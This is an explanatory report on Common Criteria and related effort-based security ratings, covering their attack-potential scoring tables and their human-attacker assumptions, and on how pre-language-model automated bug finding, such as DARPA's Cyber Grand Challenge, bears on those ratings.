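# Automated vulnerability discovery and security ratings based on attacker effort

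## What does an effort-based security rating claim?

An effort-based security rating is a claim about how capable an attacker a product can withstand. It expresses that capability as the effort an attack requires, in time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment. The best-known ratings belong to the Common Criteria, the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) under which laboratories evaluate the security of IT products such as smartcards, firewalls and operating systems. Car makers and operators of industrial plants use similar ratings. Cryptographic key lengths, bug bounties and the market prices of exploits (working attacks built on a vulnerability) also measure how much effort an attack takes, but a Common Criteria certificate relies on a laboratory's estimate.

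### Why the claim names an attacker

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets somebody break a product's security rules, for example by reading a key that the product should keep secret. No amount of testing can justify a certificate that a product has no vulnerabilities, which is what buyers would like. A test shows only how the product behaves on the inputs chosen. Even a routine that takes just two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and a machine trying a billion per second would need about 10²² years to test them all. The European *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (1991), or ITSEC, an ancestor of the Common Criteria, states that tests against a specification can reveal errors but "never the absence of errors". ITSEC therefore required analysis as well as testing at its higher levels. Analysis can go further than testing, since a mathematical proof can rule out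 an entire class of error, but only for the properties somebody specified and under their assumptions about the hardware and the surroundings.

The attacker is the other unknown. As the US National Research Council wrote in *Computers at Risk* (1991), nobody can guarantee that a system will withstand a "high-grade threat", meaning a dedicated and resourceful adversary who organises an attack as an industrial enterprise.

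Certifiers therefore promise resistance to an attacker with stated resources. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) defines attack potential as a measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability. A known weakness that takes more attack potential to exploit than the certificate covers is called a residual vulnerability and may stay in the certified product. Even below that level, the claim is only that a product that meets its assurance requirements is "less likely" to contain vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit. ISO/IEC (2022), in guidance on the revised standard, calls this the attack-based approach and contrasts it with specification-based evaluation, in which evaluators check a product against a fixed list of requirements and tests for its type.

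### From developer to certificate

According to Common Criteria, evaluations are ordered because many owners of valuable data cannot judge a product's defences themselves and do not want to take the developer's word for them. Its manual for evaluators, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (CEM, 2022), assigns four roles. The sponsor requests the evaluation and arranges the contracts. The developer makes the product and supplies evidence about it, such as design documents. The evaluator, in practice an accredited laboratory, examines the evidence, tests the product and writes a technical report. The evaluation authority, usually called the certification body and often a government agency, runs the scheme, monitors the laboratory and issues the certificate. These must be separate organisations, except that the developer may also be the sponsor, and usually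 is.

The laboratory examines the target of evaluation, which is a product, or part of one, in a stated version and configuration ("the product" from here on). A document called the security target describes the product and lists what it protects, the threats it must counter, the security functions that counter them, and the assumptions about where and how customers will use it. Developers usually start from a protection profile, a ready-made template for a type of product such as smartcards.

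IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, describes the hunt for vulnerabilities in a guide based on an earlier edition of the standard. It runs roughly as follows:

1. While reading the design documents and user guidance, the evaluators mark areas of concern.
2. They search public sources and the developer's documents for vulnerabilities that the product may have.
3. They strike out those that cannot occur if the customer keeps to the assumptions in the security target.
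4. For the rest they devise attack scenarios and estimate the attack potential that each would need.
5. They try the attacks on the product, skipping any that obviously need more attack potential than the certificate will cover.
6. When an attack succeeds, they recalculate the effort from what it actually took and compare the result with the required level.

A product can pass even if an attack on it succeeds in the laboratory. In one of IPA's examples, an expert modifies an attack tool from the internet and breaks in within two weeks. That effort falls in Enhanced-Basic, the second-lowest band on the standard's points scale. A product with this flaw passes if it has to resist only Basic attackers, but fails if it has to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers.

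The security target also limits what counts as a vulnerability. IPA notes that a flaw that lets an outsider crash the product does not count unless it compromises one of the security functions in that document. The CEM puts weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms out of scope, although evaluators do check how the product implements them. Evaluators do not assess the customer's premises or staff, and they take the assumptions about them as true.

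Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) report in *sec-certs* that an evaluation takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. They collected the public records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, and they point to critical vulnerabilities in products with high assurance levels, including flaws that let attackers recover private keys. Such a discovery refutes a rating only if the attack takes less effort than the rating covers, so the conclusion depends on how accurate the effort estimate is.

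### The five AVA_VAN levels

The part of an evaluation that deals with attackers is called AVA_VAN, after the vulnerability analysis family in the standard's vulnerability assessment class. It has five levels, each of which sets how deeply the laboratory must look for vulnerabilities and which attackers the product must resist. The table combines the levels in the CEM with the Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) in Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022).

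| AVA_VAN level | Kind of analysis | Attack potential the product must resist | Attack potential needed to exploit what remains | EALs that include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vulnerability survey | Basic | Enhanced-Basic | EAL1 |
| 2 | Vulnerability analysis | Basic | Enhanced-Basic | EAL2, EAL3 |
| 3 | Focused vulnerability analysis | Enhanced-Basic | Moderate | EAL4 |
| 4 | Methodical vulnerability analysis | Moderate | High | EAL5 |
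| 5 | Advanced methodical vulnerability analysis | High | Beyond High | EAL6, EAL7 |

Levels 1 and 2 assume the same attacker, but at level 1 the laboratory looks for vulnerabilities that are already public, while at level 2 it also analyses the design for new ones. A specification from the European standards body ETSI, *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), lists the evidence that evaluators receive at each level. At level 1 they have the security target, the user guidance, the product and any public information. Level 2 adds the functional specification, the design and a description of the security architecture. Level 3 adds a selected part of the implementation, such as source code, and level 4 adds the rest of it. Level 5 adds no new kind of document, so it differs from level 4 in the attacker that evaluators must assume. For levels 1 and 2 the CEM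 expects evaluators to know the security mailing lists and bulletins, and from level 3 upwards they must also search conference papers and university theses.

*Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, explains that evaluators need not test whether attackers can exploit vulnerabilities that seem to demand more than the required attack potential. Evaluators classify these vulnerabilities as residual, and they tend to disregard attacks that are two or more bands too hard. A certificate therefore provides little information about attacks that were just out of reach at the time of the evaluation. If those attacks later become easier, the evaluation file may contain no test results for them.

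### Evaluation Assurance Levels measure something else

Buyers hear about the Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), which runs from EAL1 to EAL7, more often than about AVA_VAN. An EAL is a package of requirements covering design documents, user guidance, development practice, testing and vulnerability analysis, so resistance to attack is only one part of it. EAL1 means roughly that a laboratory tested the product's functions. At EAL7, the developer supplies formal models and specifications, and the laboratory confirms all of the developer's test results. Part 5 of the Common Criteria describes EAL4 as the highest level at which retrofitting an existing product line is likely to be economical.

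A higher EAL does not always mean resistance to a stronger attacker. Going from EAL2 to EAL3 adds more thorough testing and tighter control of the development site, but the attacker is still Basic. Going from EAL6 to EAL7 adds more formal evidence, but the attacker is still High. A sponsor can also augment an EAL by swapping one component for a stronger one, as is common with smartcards. Plain EAL4 claims resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers, while EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN level 5 claims resistance to High attackers, two bands up. Both products may be advertised with the number four, and a reader who sees "EAL4+" on a data sheet can't tell which attackers the rating covers without finding out what the plus stands for.

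### Where effort ratings came from

*IT security criteria*, a page from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), traces the criteria from the American "Orange Book" in 1983 through German national criteria in 1989 and ITSEC in 1991 to version 2.0 of the Common Criteria in 1998/99. ITSEC merged the criteria of France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and Britain's Department of Trade and Industry printed it in June 1991 for a two-year trial.

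ITSEC graded correctness, from E0 to E6, separately from effectiveness. Effectiveness included the "strength of mechanisms", the only aspect for which evaluators had to consider the resources an attacker would need. Each mechanism was rated basic, medium or high. A basic mechanism protected against accidents, but a knowledgeable attacker might defeat it. A medium mechanism protected against attackers with limited opportunities or resources. Only an attacker with a great deal of expertise, opportunity and resources could defeat a high-rated mechanism.

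The rating covered only direct attacks, which are attacks on the principle of a mechanism, such as guessing a password. ITSEC treated ways around a mechanism separately, requiring the sponsor to show that no known vulnerability was exploitable in the intended environment.

The Common Criteria adopted the idea and broadened it. According to the Common Criteria (1999), version 2.0 appeared in May 1998 and became an ISO standard in June 1999 with minor, mostly editorial changes. Early versions kept a separate "strength of function" rating for passwords and similar mechanisms. Version 3.1, in 2006, merged that rating into AVA_VAN, so one effort scale now covers both guessed passwords and programming errors. The effort of guessing a password can be calculated by dividing the number of possible passwords by the attempts the product allows per minute, but the effort of finding an unknown error in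 a program depends on who is looking and with what tools. The CEM describes its point values as "not mathematically proven" and allows certification bodies to adjust them for particular technologies.

### The same idea in cars and factories

Car makers rate attacks with nearly the same method. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, they judge attack feasibility, meaning how easily somebody could carry out a given attack, and combine it with the harm the attack would do to get a risk rating. Engineers use this rating to decide which threats to treat first, and there is no pass mark for resistance. United Nations Regulation No. 155 drives demand for these assessments along the supply chain. Attack potential is one of the three methods the standard recommends for judging feasibility, and it uses the same five factors as the CEM. The cut-offs between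 bands are also the same, except that the car standard merges the two lowest bands into one and calls it "high" feasibility.

In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting compared this method with HEAVENS, an automotive model that leaves out elapsed time. They set the points for time at half the sum of the points for expertise, knowledge, access and equipment. Across all 256 combinations of those four factors, the two methods gave the same feasibility in 189 cases and never differed by more than one step. Some of that agreement comes from the formula, which calculates time from the other factors. That is a fair first guess for human attackers, but it would be unreliable for an attacker using a tool that searches code a hundred times faster than they can.

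IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, defines four security levels by the attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation, without using points. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against a deliberate attacker with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation. At level 3 the attacker has sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial systems. At level 4 the attacker has more resources and stronger motivation. The CEM also mentions motivation as part of attack potential, but doesn't include it in its five factors and treats it mostly as a sign of how much expertise and equipment an attacker is willing to acquire.

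### Who relies on the ratings

Banks and card networks rely on effort-based ratings for payment card chips, through Common Criteria certificates and a parallel scheme run by EMVCo, the card networks' standards body. Passport authorities rely on them for electronic passport chips, commonly at AVA_VAN level 5. Government purchasers in several countries include Common Criteria certificates in their procurement rules.

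The European Union's Cybersecurity Act also describes assurance levels in terms of attackers. According to ETSI's summary, "substantial" assurance aims to minimise the risk from attackers with limited skills and resources, and "high" assurance the risk from attackers with significant skills and resources. The EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, assigns AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2 to "substantial" and levels 3 to 5 to "high".

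All these ratings were developed when the effort behind an attack was mostly human, consisting of an expert's weeks of work and the difficulty of finding such an expert. Machines now find vulnerabilities and build exploits for some of them. Can a buyer still use a rating calibrated to human effort to judge which attackers a product resists? If not, can evaluators repair the rating with the same machines, or must assurance be based on something else?

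## How is an attack's difficulty scored, and where does the score assume a human?

Evaluators score an attack by giving it points for each of five factors (elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment) and adding them up. Harder attacks get higher totals. The product can claim a rating level only if the lowest total among the successful attacks reaches that level's threshold.

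The two main point tables are a general one, in the Common Criteria manual for evaluators (the CEM), and one for smartcards and similar devices. For those devices, laboratories in the EU scheme use the table in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. That table builds on the experience of laboratories and the card industry. The general values below are from the 2022 edition of the CEM. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects cross-references in the annex on vulnerability assessment but does not change the points. A newer edition of the manual, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), includes that annex as binding text.

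### The five factors

Elapsed time runs from the attacker's first suspicion that a weakness exists, through the development of a method, to the end of the attack. Evaluators are supposed to assume the worst case when they estimate it.

Expertise means general knowledge of the type of product and of attack methods. A layman has none. A proficient person knows the security behavior of this type of product. An expert also understands the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and knows the techniques for devising new attacks. The top level, multiple experts, applies only when different steps of the attack require expertise in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

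Knowledge of the product covers what the attacker must know about the specific product. Anyone can find public information, for instance on the internet. The developer shares restricted information with other organisations under non-disclosure agreements, keeps sensitive information within particular teams, and lets only a few individuals see critical information. If an attack needs several kinds of information, the evaluator scores the most closely guarded one.

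Window of opportunity measures how much access to the product the attack requires. It is "easy" if the attacker needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies, "moderate" up to a month and a hundred copies, and "difficult" beyond either limit. If attackers can work on their own copy at home with no risk of detection, they have unlimited access and this factor adds no points. If the window is too short for the attack to work, the evaluator treats the attack as impossible and does not add up the points. The CEM gives the example of a key that changes every week when the attack takes two.

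Equipment is standard if an attacker can get it readily, such as a debugger, a protocol analyser or simple scripts from the internet. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire. The CEM's examples are power-analysis tools, longer attack programs and hundreds of PCs linked over the internet, though an attacker can now readily rent that many machines from a cloud provider. Bespoke equipment is specially made, subject to controlled distribution or very expensive, and can include very sophisticated software.

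### The general scale

| Rating factor | Points in the CEM |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month and 7 for two months; then 10, 13, 15 and 17 for three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
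| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: attack not possible |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

The next table converts totals into ratings. Its last column belongs to the smartcard scale, which has its own points and higher thresholds.

| Attackers the product resists | Highest AVA_VAN level it can claim | Cheapest successful attack, CEM points | Cheapest successful attack, smartcard points |
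|---|---|---|---|
| Not even Basic | None | 0–9 | 0–15 |
| Basic | 2 | 10–13 | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 3 | 14–19 | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 4 | 20–24 | 25–30 |
| High | 5 | 25 or more | 31 or more |

The names of the point ranges can mislead, because the CEM names each range after the attacker who can carry out the attack, while ENISA names it after the attacker the product still resists. An attack that scores 21 points in the CEM needs High attack potential, so a product vulnerable to it resists attackers only up to Moderate.

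Example A is a network program whose source code anybody can download. An expert using ordinary tools takes between four and five months to find a flaw and build a working attack. The attack scores 15 points for time and 6 for expertise. The other three factors add nothing because the code is public, the expert can run the program at home for as long as necessary, and the tools are standard. The total is 21, so the product can claim AVA_VAN level 4 but not level 5. The CEM also uses a total of 21 to illustrate how a product fails at level 5.

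A little over two months of one expert's work makes the difference between level 3 and level 5 for this product. If the expert had finished within four months, the total would be 19 and the product would reach only level 3, which requires resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers. If the expert had needed more than six months, the total would be 25, enough for level 5, which requires resistance to High attackers.

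For some attacks, evaluators can calculate the time instead of estimating it. In a worked example in the CEM, users log in at a terminal with a four- to six-digit number that can't repeat a digit or be a run such as 7654. In the worst case the user picks only four digits, which leaves 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possibilities. The terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong attempt but resets its count after five minutes, so an attacker can make five attempts every five minutes without locking it. On average the attacker needs 2,513 attempts, which take about 42 hours. A layman can do this with no special knowledge or equipment, so the attack scores 1 point in total, below the 10 needed to claim any resistance.

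The 42 hours come from the terminal's limit on attempts, so a more skilful attacker can't make one terminal accept guesses any faster. Nothing in Example A's program determines the five months in this way.

The CEM acknowledges that its scale is rough. Nobody has proven the values mathematically, and the factors are often not independent. Attackers can trade one factor for another, for example by using expertise or equipment to save time. Evaluators may choose values between the steps when a case falls near a boundary. They must also consider weaknesses in combination, because one can make another easier to exploit, and several flaws that each score high can together justify a lower rating. The model does not account for an attack's reliance on unlikely luck, although an evaluator may use that to justify a different rating.

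### The smartcard scale

ENISA has evaluators score an attack on a smartcard in two phases and add the results. Identification covers creating the attack and demonstrating it for the first time, and it produces a script with step-by-step instructions. Exploitation covers repeating the attack on another copy of the card with that script, and evaluators assume that a different attacker does it. This phase can still be difficult, since somebody who knows how to extract the key from one bank card may need a laboratory and several days to extract it from the next. ENISA separates the phases because users of certificates need to know how difficult an attack is after somebody has published the script.

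This is a cautious assumption, since rival criminal groups may not share their methods. ENISA also tells evaluators to give no points for exploitation if identification yields a master key common to all the cards, because the attack then doesn't have to be repeated.

| Rating factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
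| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months (exceptional) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted information | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive information | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical information | 6 | 5 |
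| | Critical+ information | 9 | Not practical |
| Access to samples | Under 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | Public or not needed | 0 | Not allowed |
| | Restricted | 2 | Not allowed |
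| | Sensitive | 5 | Not allowed |
| | Critical | 9 | Not allowed |

The sixth factor concerns special copies of the card that let an evaluator switch off some defences or set the secret key. An attacker might steal such copies or obtain them from an insider. If the laboratory has used them, it scores the attack twice, once with the copies and once as an outsider would have to do it without them, and normally keeps the lower total.

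Several factors also have a "not practical" entry, which gives the card a High rating whatever the other factors are. An attack is not practical if, for example, it needs more samples than anybody could plausibly collect. If the developer makes 20,000 cards, the limits are 1,025 samples for identification and 248 for exploitation. An attack can also take too long. If a card holds only its own keys and the issuer blocks them within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is not practical. If someone found a way to do it in an afternoon, the evaluator would have to add up the points, and the total might be low.

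ENISA rates equipment mainly by its purchase price. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is standard, €10,000 to €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. For example, a high-end oscilloscope is specialised, while a high-end focused ion beam, which can cut and rejoin the wiring inside a chip, is bespoke.

In Example B, an expert with specialised equipment takes more than a month to work out an attack on a smartcard, using public information and fewer than ten cards. Identification scores 5 for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment, for a subtotal of 13. Using the resulting script, a proficient attacker with the same kind of equipment can repeat the attack on another card in under a day. Exploitation scores 3 for time, 2 for expertise and 4 for equipment, for a subtotal of 9. The total of 22 means the card resists Enhanced-Basic attackers. It could qualify for AVA_VAN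 level 3, two levels below what passport authorities commonly require.

The scale gives time the most weight when the attacker must spend it again on every card. Work that takes just under a day earns 1 point in identification but 3 in exploitation, presumably because a day per card limits how many cards a thief can break, while a day of preparation does not. The CEM does not score identification and exploitation separately. Nearly all the 21 points in Example A are for identification, and once somebody has published a working exploit, the next attacker may need only minutes.

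The laboratory has to justify each value in the total, and the developer can challenge the calculation before certification. If they cannot agree, the certification body decides. The result is a judgement that all three organisations can accept, and two of them have usually seen how similar attacks on other products were scored.

### How much of the score is time and skill

Automation most directly affects elapsed time and expertise, so the table shows the maximum points these two factors alone can contribute on each scale, excluding "not practical" entries.

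| Scale | Most from time | Most from expertise | Together | Needed to resist High attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 19 | 8 | 27 | 25 |
| Smartcards, with the exceptional "over four months" row | 16 | 13 | 29 | 31 |
| Smartcards, without that row | 13 | 13 | 26 | 31 |

On the general scale, a product can therefore earn the highest rating even if nothing about it is secret, access to it is unlimited, and attacking it takes no unusual equipment. It is enough that an attack would take one expert more than six months, which scores 19 points for time and 6 for expertise, or 25 in total. All of Example A's 21 points also come from time and expertise.

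On the smartcard scale, time and expertise alone contribute at most 29 points, two short of the top rating. Any attack on a card also needs at least a card reader, and standard equipment adds 3 points over the two phases, which brings the total to 32. But to reach 32 this way, several experts would have to spend more than four months on every card they broke, and few real attacks are like that. In Example B, time and expertise supply 15 of the 22 points, and equipment supplies the other 7.

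The secrecy of the information an attack requires can add as much to its score as the skill it requires. *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity* (Andrukiewicz and Krawiec, 2025) describes how the evaluation laboratory of Poland's National Institute of Telecommunications scored an attempt to make a remote electronic-signature service sign a request from someone who had not logged in. The laboratory needed to show that its tests of the service were demanding enough for AVA_VAN level 5. The point values came from CSPN, a French certification scheme for software, and derive from the CEM. More than a month of work earned 7 points, multiple experts 8, critical knowledge 11, easy access 1 and specialised software 2, for a total of 29.

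The laboratory scored some of these factors generously. It chose "multiple experts" because the attack required complex software, although the CEM reserves that level for attacks that need experts in strictly different fields, and it also gave equipment points for the same software. With one expert and no points for equipment, the total is 25, exactly the CEM's threshold for level 5, so the conclusion still holds. The 11 points for knowledge matter more. The testers had read the source code, which the developer keeps secret. If the code had been public, as in Example A, the original total would have been 18, which is two levels short of what the laboratory had to show.

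Andrukiewicz and Krawiec also point out that software evaluators have no commonly recognised source of attack methods. Smartcard evaluators can use the catalogue of attacks in ENISA's guidance and rated examples that certification bodies can supply. A software laboratory has less to check its estimates against, and it uses the scale on which estimates of time and skill matter most.

### Where the score assumes a human

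Elapsed time is calendar time, and neither scale counts how many people work on the attack. The CEM describes the attacker as one person, or several with complementary knowledge. Several proficient people working together still count as proficient, and experts in the same field count as one expert. Suppose the attack in Example A takes one expert 20 weeks and scores 21. If 20 such experts could divide the work perfectly and finish in a week, the labour would still be 20 expert-weeks, but the attack would score only 1 + 6 = 7, and the product would not qualify as resistant even to Basic attackers.

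The table has no row for the cost of assembling a large team. This is a tolerable simplification for human attackers, because twenty specialists in one kind of software are hard to find, they get in each other's way, and a search for flaws is hard to divide among them. An evaluator who took the "worst case" literally would have to assume such a team anyway. The missing row becomes important with a program that searches for flaws, because it can run in as many copies as its owner will pay for.

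The CEM's time scale also has a floor and a ceiling. An attack that takes a minute scores the same as one that takes a day, and one that takes seven months scores the same as one that takes ten years. Those limits suit an attacker who works in days and gives up after a year or so.

Points for expertise make sense only if experts are scarce. Under ENISA's definitions, a proficient attacker can follow someone else's written procedure and adjust the settings described in a manual. An expert can turn a newly published paper into a working attack, devise a new technique, or adapt a complex attack to a particular product's defences. Moving from proficient to expert takes years of training and adds 3 points for identification on both scales.

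Tools can replace some of that ability, and both scales give far fewer points for tools than for human skill. ENISA lists fuzzing software (which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes), static code analysers and high-end graphics cards as standard equipment, worth 1 point in identification and 2 in exploitation. The CEM gives standard equipment no points. When an expert's skill goes into a program that anyone can download, the attack loses points for expertise and gains few or none for equipment. The CEM mentions this possibility when it discusses freely distributed attack tools that need little expertise. ENISA covers only the stage when the attacker has to develop complex software specially. The evaluator may count either the software as bespoke equipment or the time and skill spent writing it, but the software earns no more points after identification.

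ENISA expects to revise its lists of equipment as computing power grows and tools become cheaper. The European Commission, which decides which guidance documents apply under the EUCC, wants those documents to keep up with technology and the threat landscape. The tables can therefore change, but moving an oscilloscope from one price band to another is a much smaller revision than reassessing what a month of expert time is worth.

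Motivation also limits human attackers, though the CEM assigns no points for it. Security teams rely on this limit when they assume that no expert will spend five months on an obscure product. That assumption is sound as long as those months are expensive for the attacker. It weakens when a search costs little, because even a small payoff then justifies the search, and the attacker doesn't need to choose a particular target.

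The last assumption concerns how long the laboratory's evaluators spend on testing. ENISA's guideline for testing a new chip at AVA_VAN level 5 is about three person-months, in addition to the vulnerability analysis that comes first. For a product built on an already certified chip, the guideline is one to three person-months. A laboratory may depart from these figures if it gives the certification body its reasons. ENISA says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product in practice.

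Yet the certificate is supposed to hold against attackers who spend longer than the laboratory does. On the general scale, level 5 rules out a successful attack by one expert working for six months on public code, because that attack would score only 17 + 6 = 23. Laboratories make up for having less time with advantages that outsiders lack. They have the design documents and source code, can use open samples, and know which attacks worked on similar products. They can also extrapolate from measurements. If these show that a partly successful attack would recover the whole key in five months, the laboratory may score it at five months without waiting. ENISA allows the "over four months" row only with such measurements, not on the basis of intuition or lucky hits.

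For public-source software, the laboratory loses the most important of these advantages because the attacker reads the same code. A laboratory that gave Example A three person-months would run out of time before the expert in the example had finished, unless its other advantages made up the difference. The amount of code adds to the time pressure. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes standards for secure chips and devices, says one problem in software assessment is covering a large amount of complex code and a long list of public vulnerabilities in limited time. As long as attackers were also people with limited time, three person-months of laboratory work gave a reasonable sample of what they would find.

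### How automation makes a rating wrong

Automation can undermine a rating by three routes.

Weaknesses the laboratory knew about can become easier to exploit after the evaluation. For example, a residual vulnerability might score 25 on the day of the evaluation because exploiting it would take one expert more than six months of work on public code. If somebody then publishes a tool that lets a proficient person do the same in two weeks, the score falls to 5 (2 for time and 3 for expertise), even though the product has not changed. ETSI warns developers that attackers refine and distribute their methods, and that a system which resists High attackers when it is released may in time resist only Basic ones.

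The smartcard guidance has a rule that partly addresses this problem. When a laboratory invents a new type of attack, the time and expertise spent inventing it count towards the score of each card the attack breaks, until a date that the certification body sets and the EU scheme harmonises. After that date, evaluators assume attackers have the method, so a card that depended on those points will score lower at its next evaluation. The rule works because evaluators know the attack and can rescore it. It would be harder to apply to residual vulnerabilities that the laboratory never tested.

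Correcting the scores does not account for weaknesses the laboratory missed, because those have no score. The laboratory takes the smallest total among the attacks it found, while the product's true resistance is the smallest total among all possible attacks, including those nobody has thought of. So even if every score is accurate, the laboratory's figure is an upper limit, which further searches can only confirm or lower. How close it is to the truth depends on how thorough the laboratory's search was compared with later ones. When later searches also took a few person-months of expert work, most products would get little more scrutiny after certification than before it. Cheap automated search can make later scrutiny much more thorough than the laboratory's, even if an expert could have found each individual attack in a week.

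The third route is that one search can serve attacks on many targets. Both scales score an attack on a single product, as though the attacker had chosen it in advance and made the whole effort for that product alone. Suppose a team spends six weeks building a program that looks for a certain type of flaw, then runs it on sixty products. If an evaluator assigns all six weeks to one product, the time scores 7 points in the CEM. If the evaluator divides it among all sixty, each product's share is less than a day, which scores 0. The CEM doesn't specify which is right. The first is closer to right for a product with a determined enemy. If the attacker would be content with any of the sixty, the effort needed to succeed is the effort needed to break the weakest.

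Shared code has a similar effect. If the flaw in Example A is in a library that a hundred other products use, one expert's five months of work may be enough to attack all of them, yet a laboratory evaluating each product on its own would give each the full 21 points. The smartcard scale reduces this problem by scoring exploitation separately. In Example B, anyone who has the script still needs specialised equipment and most of a day for each card, so those 9 points apply to every card after the first.

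## What could machines find before language models?

Programs that search other programs for flaws are decades older than today's language models, so automation is not new to the people who rate products. The best evidence of what the older tools could do comes from a 2016 contest in which machines attacked one another without human help, and from a fuzzing service Google has run since that year.

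### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, modelled its Cyber Grand Challenge on capture the flag, a game in which teams of hackers run identical sets of programs, break into one another's copies and repair their own. The players in DARPA's contest were cyber reasoning systems, machines that find, prove and patch software flaws on their own, and their builders could not intervene during play.

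DARPA greatly simplified the task. The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system with just seven system calls (requests such as receiving data or reserving memory), whereas Linux has more than 300. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), who built one of the finalists as the team Shellphish, explain in *Mechanical Phish* that many analysis tools have to model the effect of every system call, so the short list saved the teams much tedious work. According to slides by Shellphish (2015), DECREE also lacked two common defences: it did not randomise the position of programs in memory, and it did not stop data from running as code. The programs were new, mostly small, and full of bugs that DARPA had planted.

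More than 100 teams signed up for the Cyber Grand Challenge. In the qualifying round, their systems received about 130 unfamiliar programs and only had to crash them. Shellphish, one of the teams, had started work two and a half weeks earlier, and its system, Mechanical Phish, crashed 42. The final, on 4 August 2016, required working exploits. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event, the final ran for 96 rounds over 9 hours and 12 minutes, an average of just under six minutes per round. Each of the seven finalists had 64 servers with 1,280 processor cores in total.

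fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, pieced together the scoring from DARPA's documents. In each round, a machine's score for each program was

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patch slowed the program down or broke it. Security was 2 if no rival had an exploit that worked on the machine's copy, and otherwise 1. Evaluation rose from 1 towards 2 as the machine's own exploit worked against more rivals. A perfect machine would have earned 400 points per program, while one that did nothing would have earned 200, or 100 if a rival had an exploit.

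| System | Team | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 |
| Xandra | TECHx | 262,036 |
| *A machine that did nothing (estimate)* | | *258,500* |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | 254,452 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red | 251,759 |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | 247,534 |
| Jima | CSDS | 246,437 |
| Crspy | disekt | 236,248 |

The possible total was 568,800. An idle machine would have come third and won $750,000. fuzyll warns that this estimate may be too generous, because some exploits that failed against patched copies might have worked against a machine that never patched. But Shoshitaishvili and colleagues ran a similar calculation and also put the idle machine third, with 255,678 points. Mayhem won even though delays in receiving data left it idle for about the last 30 rounds.

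The ranking is therefore poor evidence about bug finding. Machines lost points by patching, since they forfeited a round of defence for every new version of a program, and Mechanical Phish patched everything as soon as it could. Its builders calculate that it would have scored 271,506 points, enough for first place, if it had patched only the programs it could exploit itself. The number of programs each machine exploited is more informative. Mechanical Phish exploited 15 of the 82, and the next best machine exploited 11.

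### How the machines searched

Almost every contestant used symbolic execution, and the leading systems combined it with fuzzing. The two methods have opposite weaknesses. Suppose a program reads a message and rejects it unless the first four bytes match a fixed value. A fuzzer that guesses all four bytes at random has one chance in 2³², or about 4.3 billion, of passing. Symbolic execution treats the message as an unknown, follows the program's instructions, and collects the conditions that the message must meet to reach a chosen branch. A solver then finds a message that meets them. TechSpot's *Mayhem is a machine that can automatically detect, exploit, and patch cybersecurity* quotes David Brumley, whose company built Mayhem, comparing this to solving "x + 5 = 7".

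Symbolic execution is slow, and the number of paths grows quickly. Thirty independent yes-or-no branches in a row make about a billion paths. The machines therefore used the fuzzer for most of the searching. In Mechanical Phish, the symbolic executor followed each input the fuzzer had saved, looked for nearby branches the fuzzer had not reached, and solved for inputs that would reach them. The fuzzer then continued from those inputs. Mayhem's two engines exchanged inputs through a shared database. The Mayhem team's blog, quoted by Defense One (2016), describes the fuzzer as quick to find shallow bugs but poor at complex cases, and the symbolic executor as good at deep paths but too slow to explore them all.

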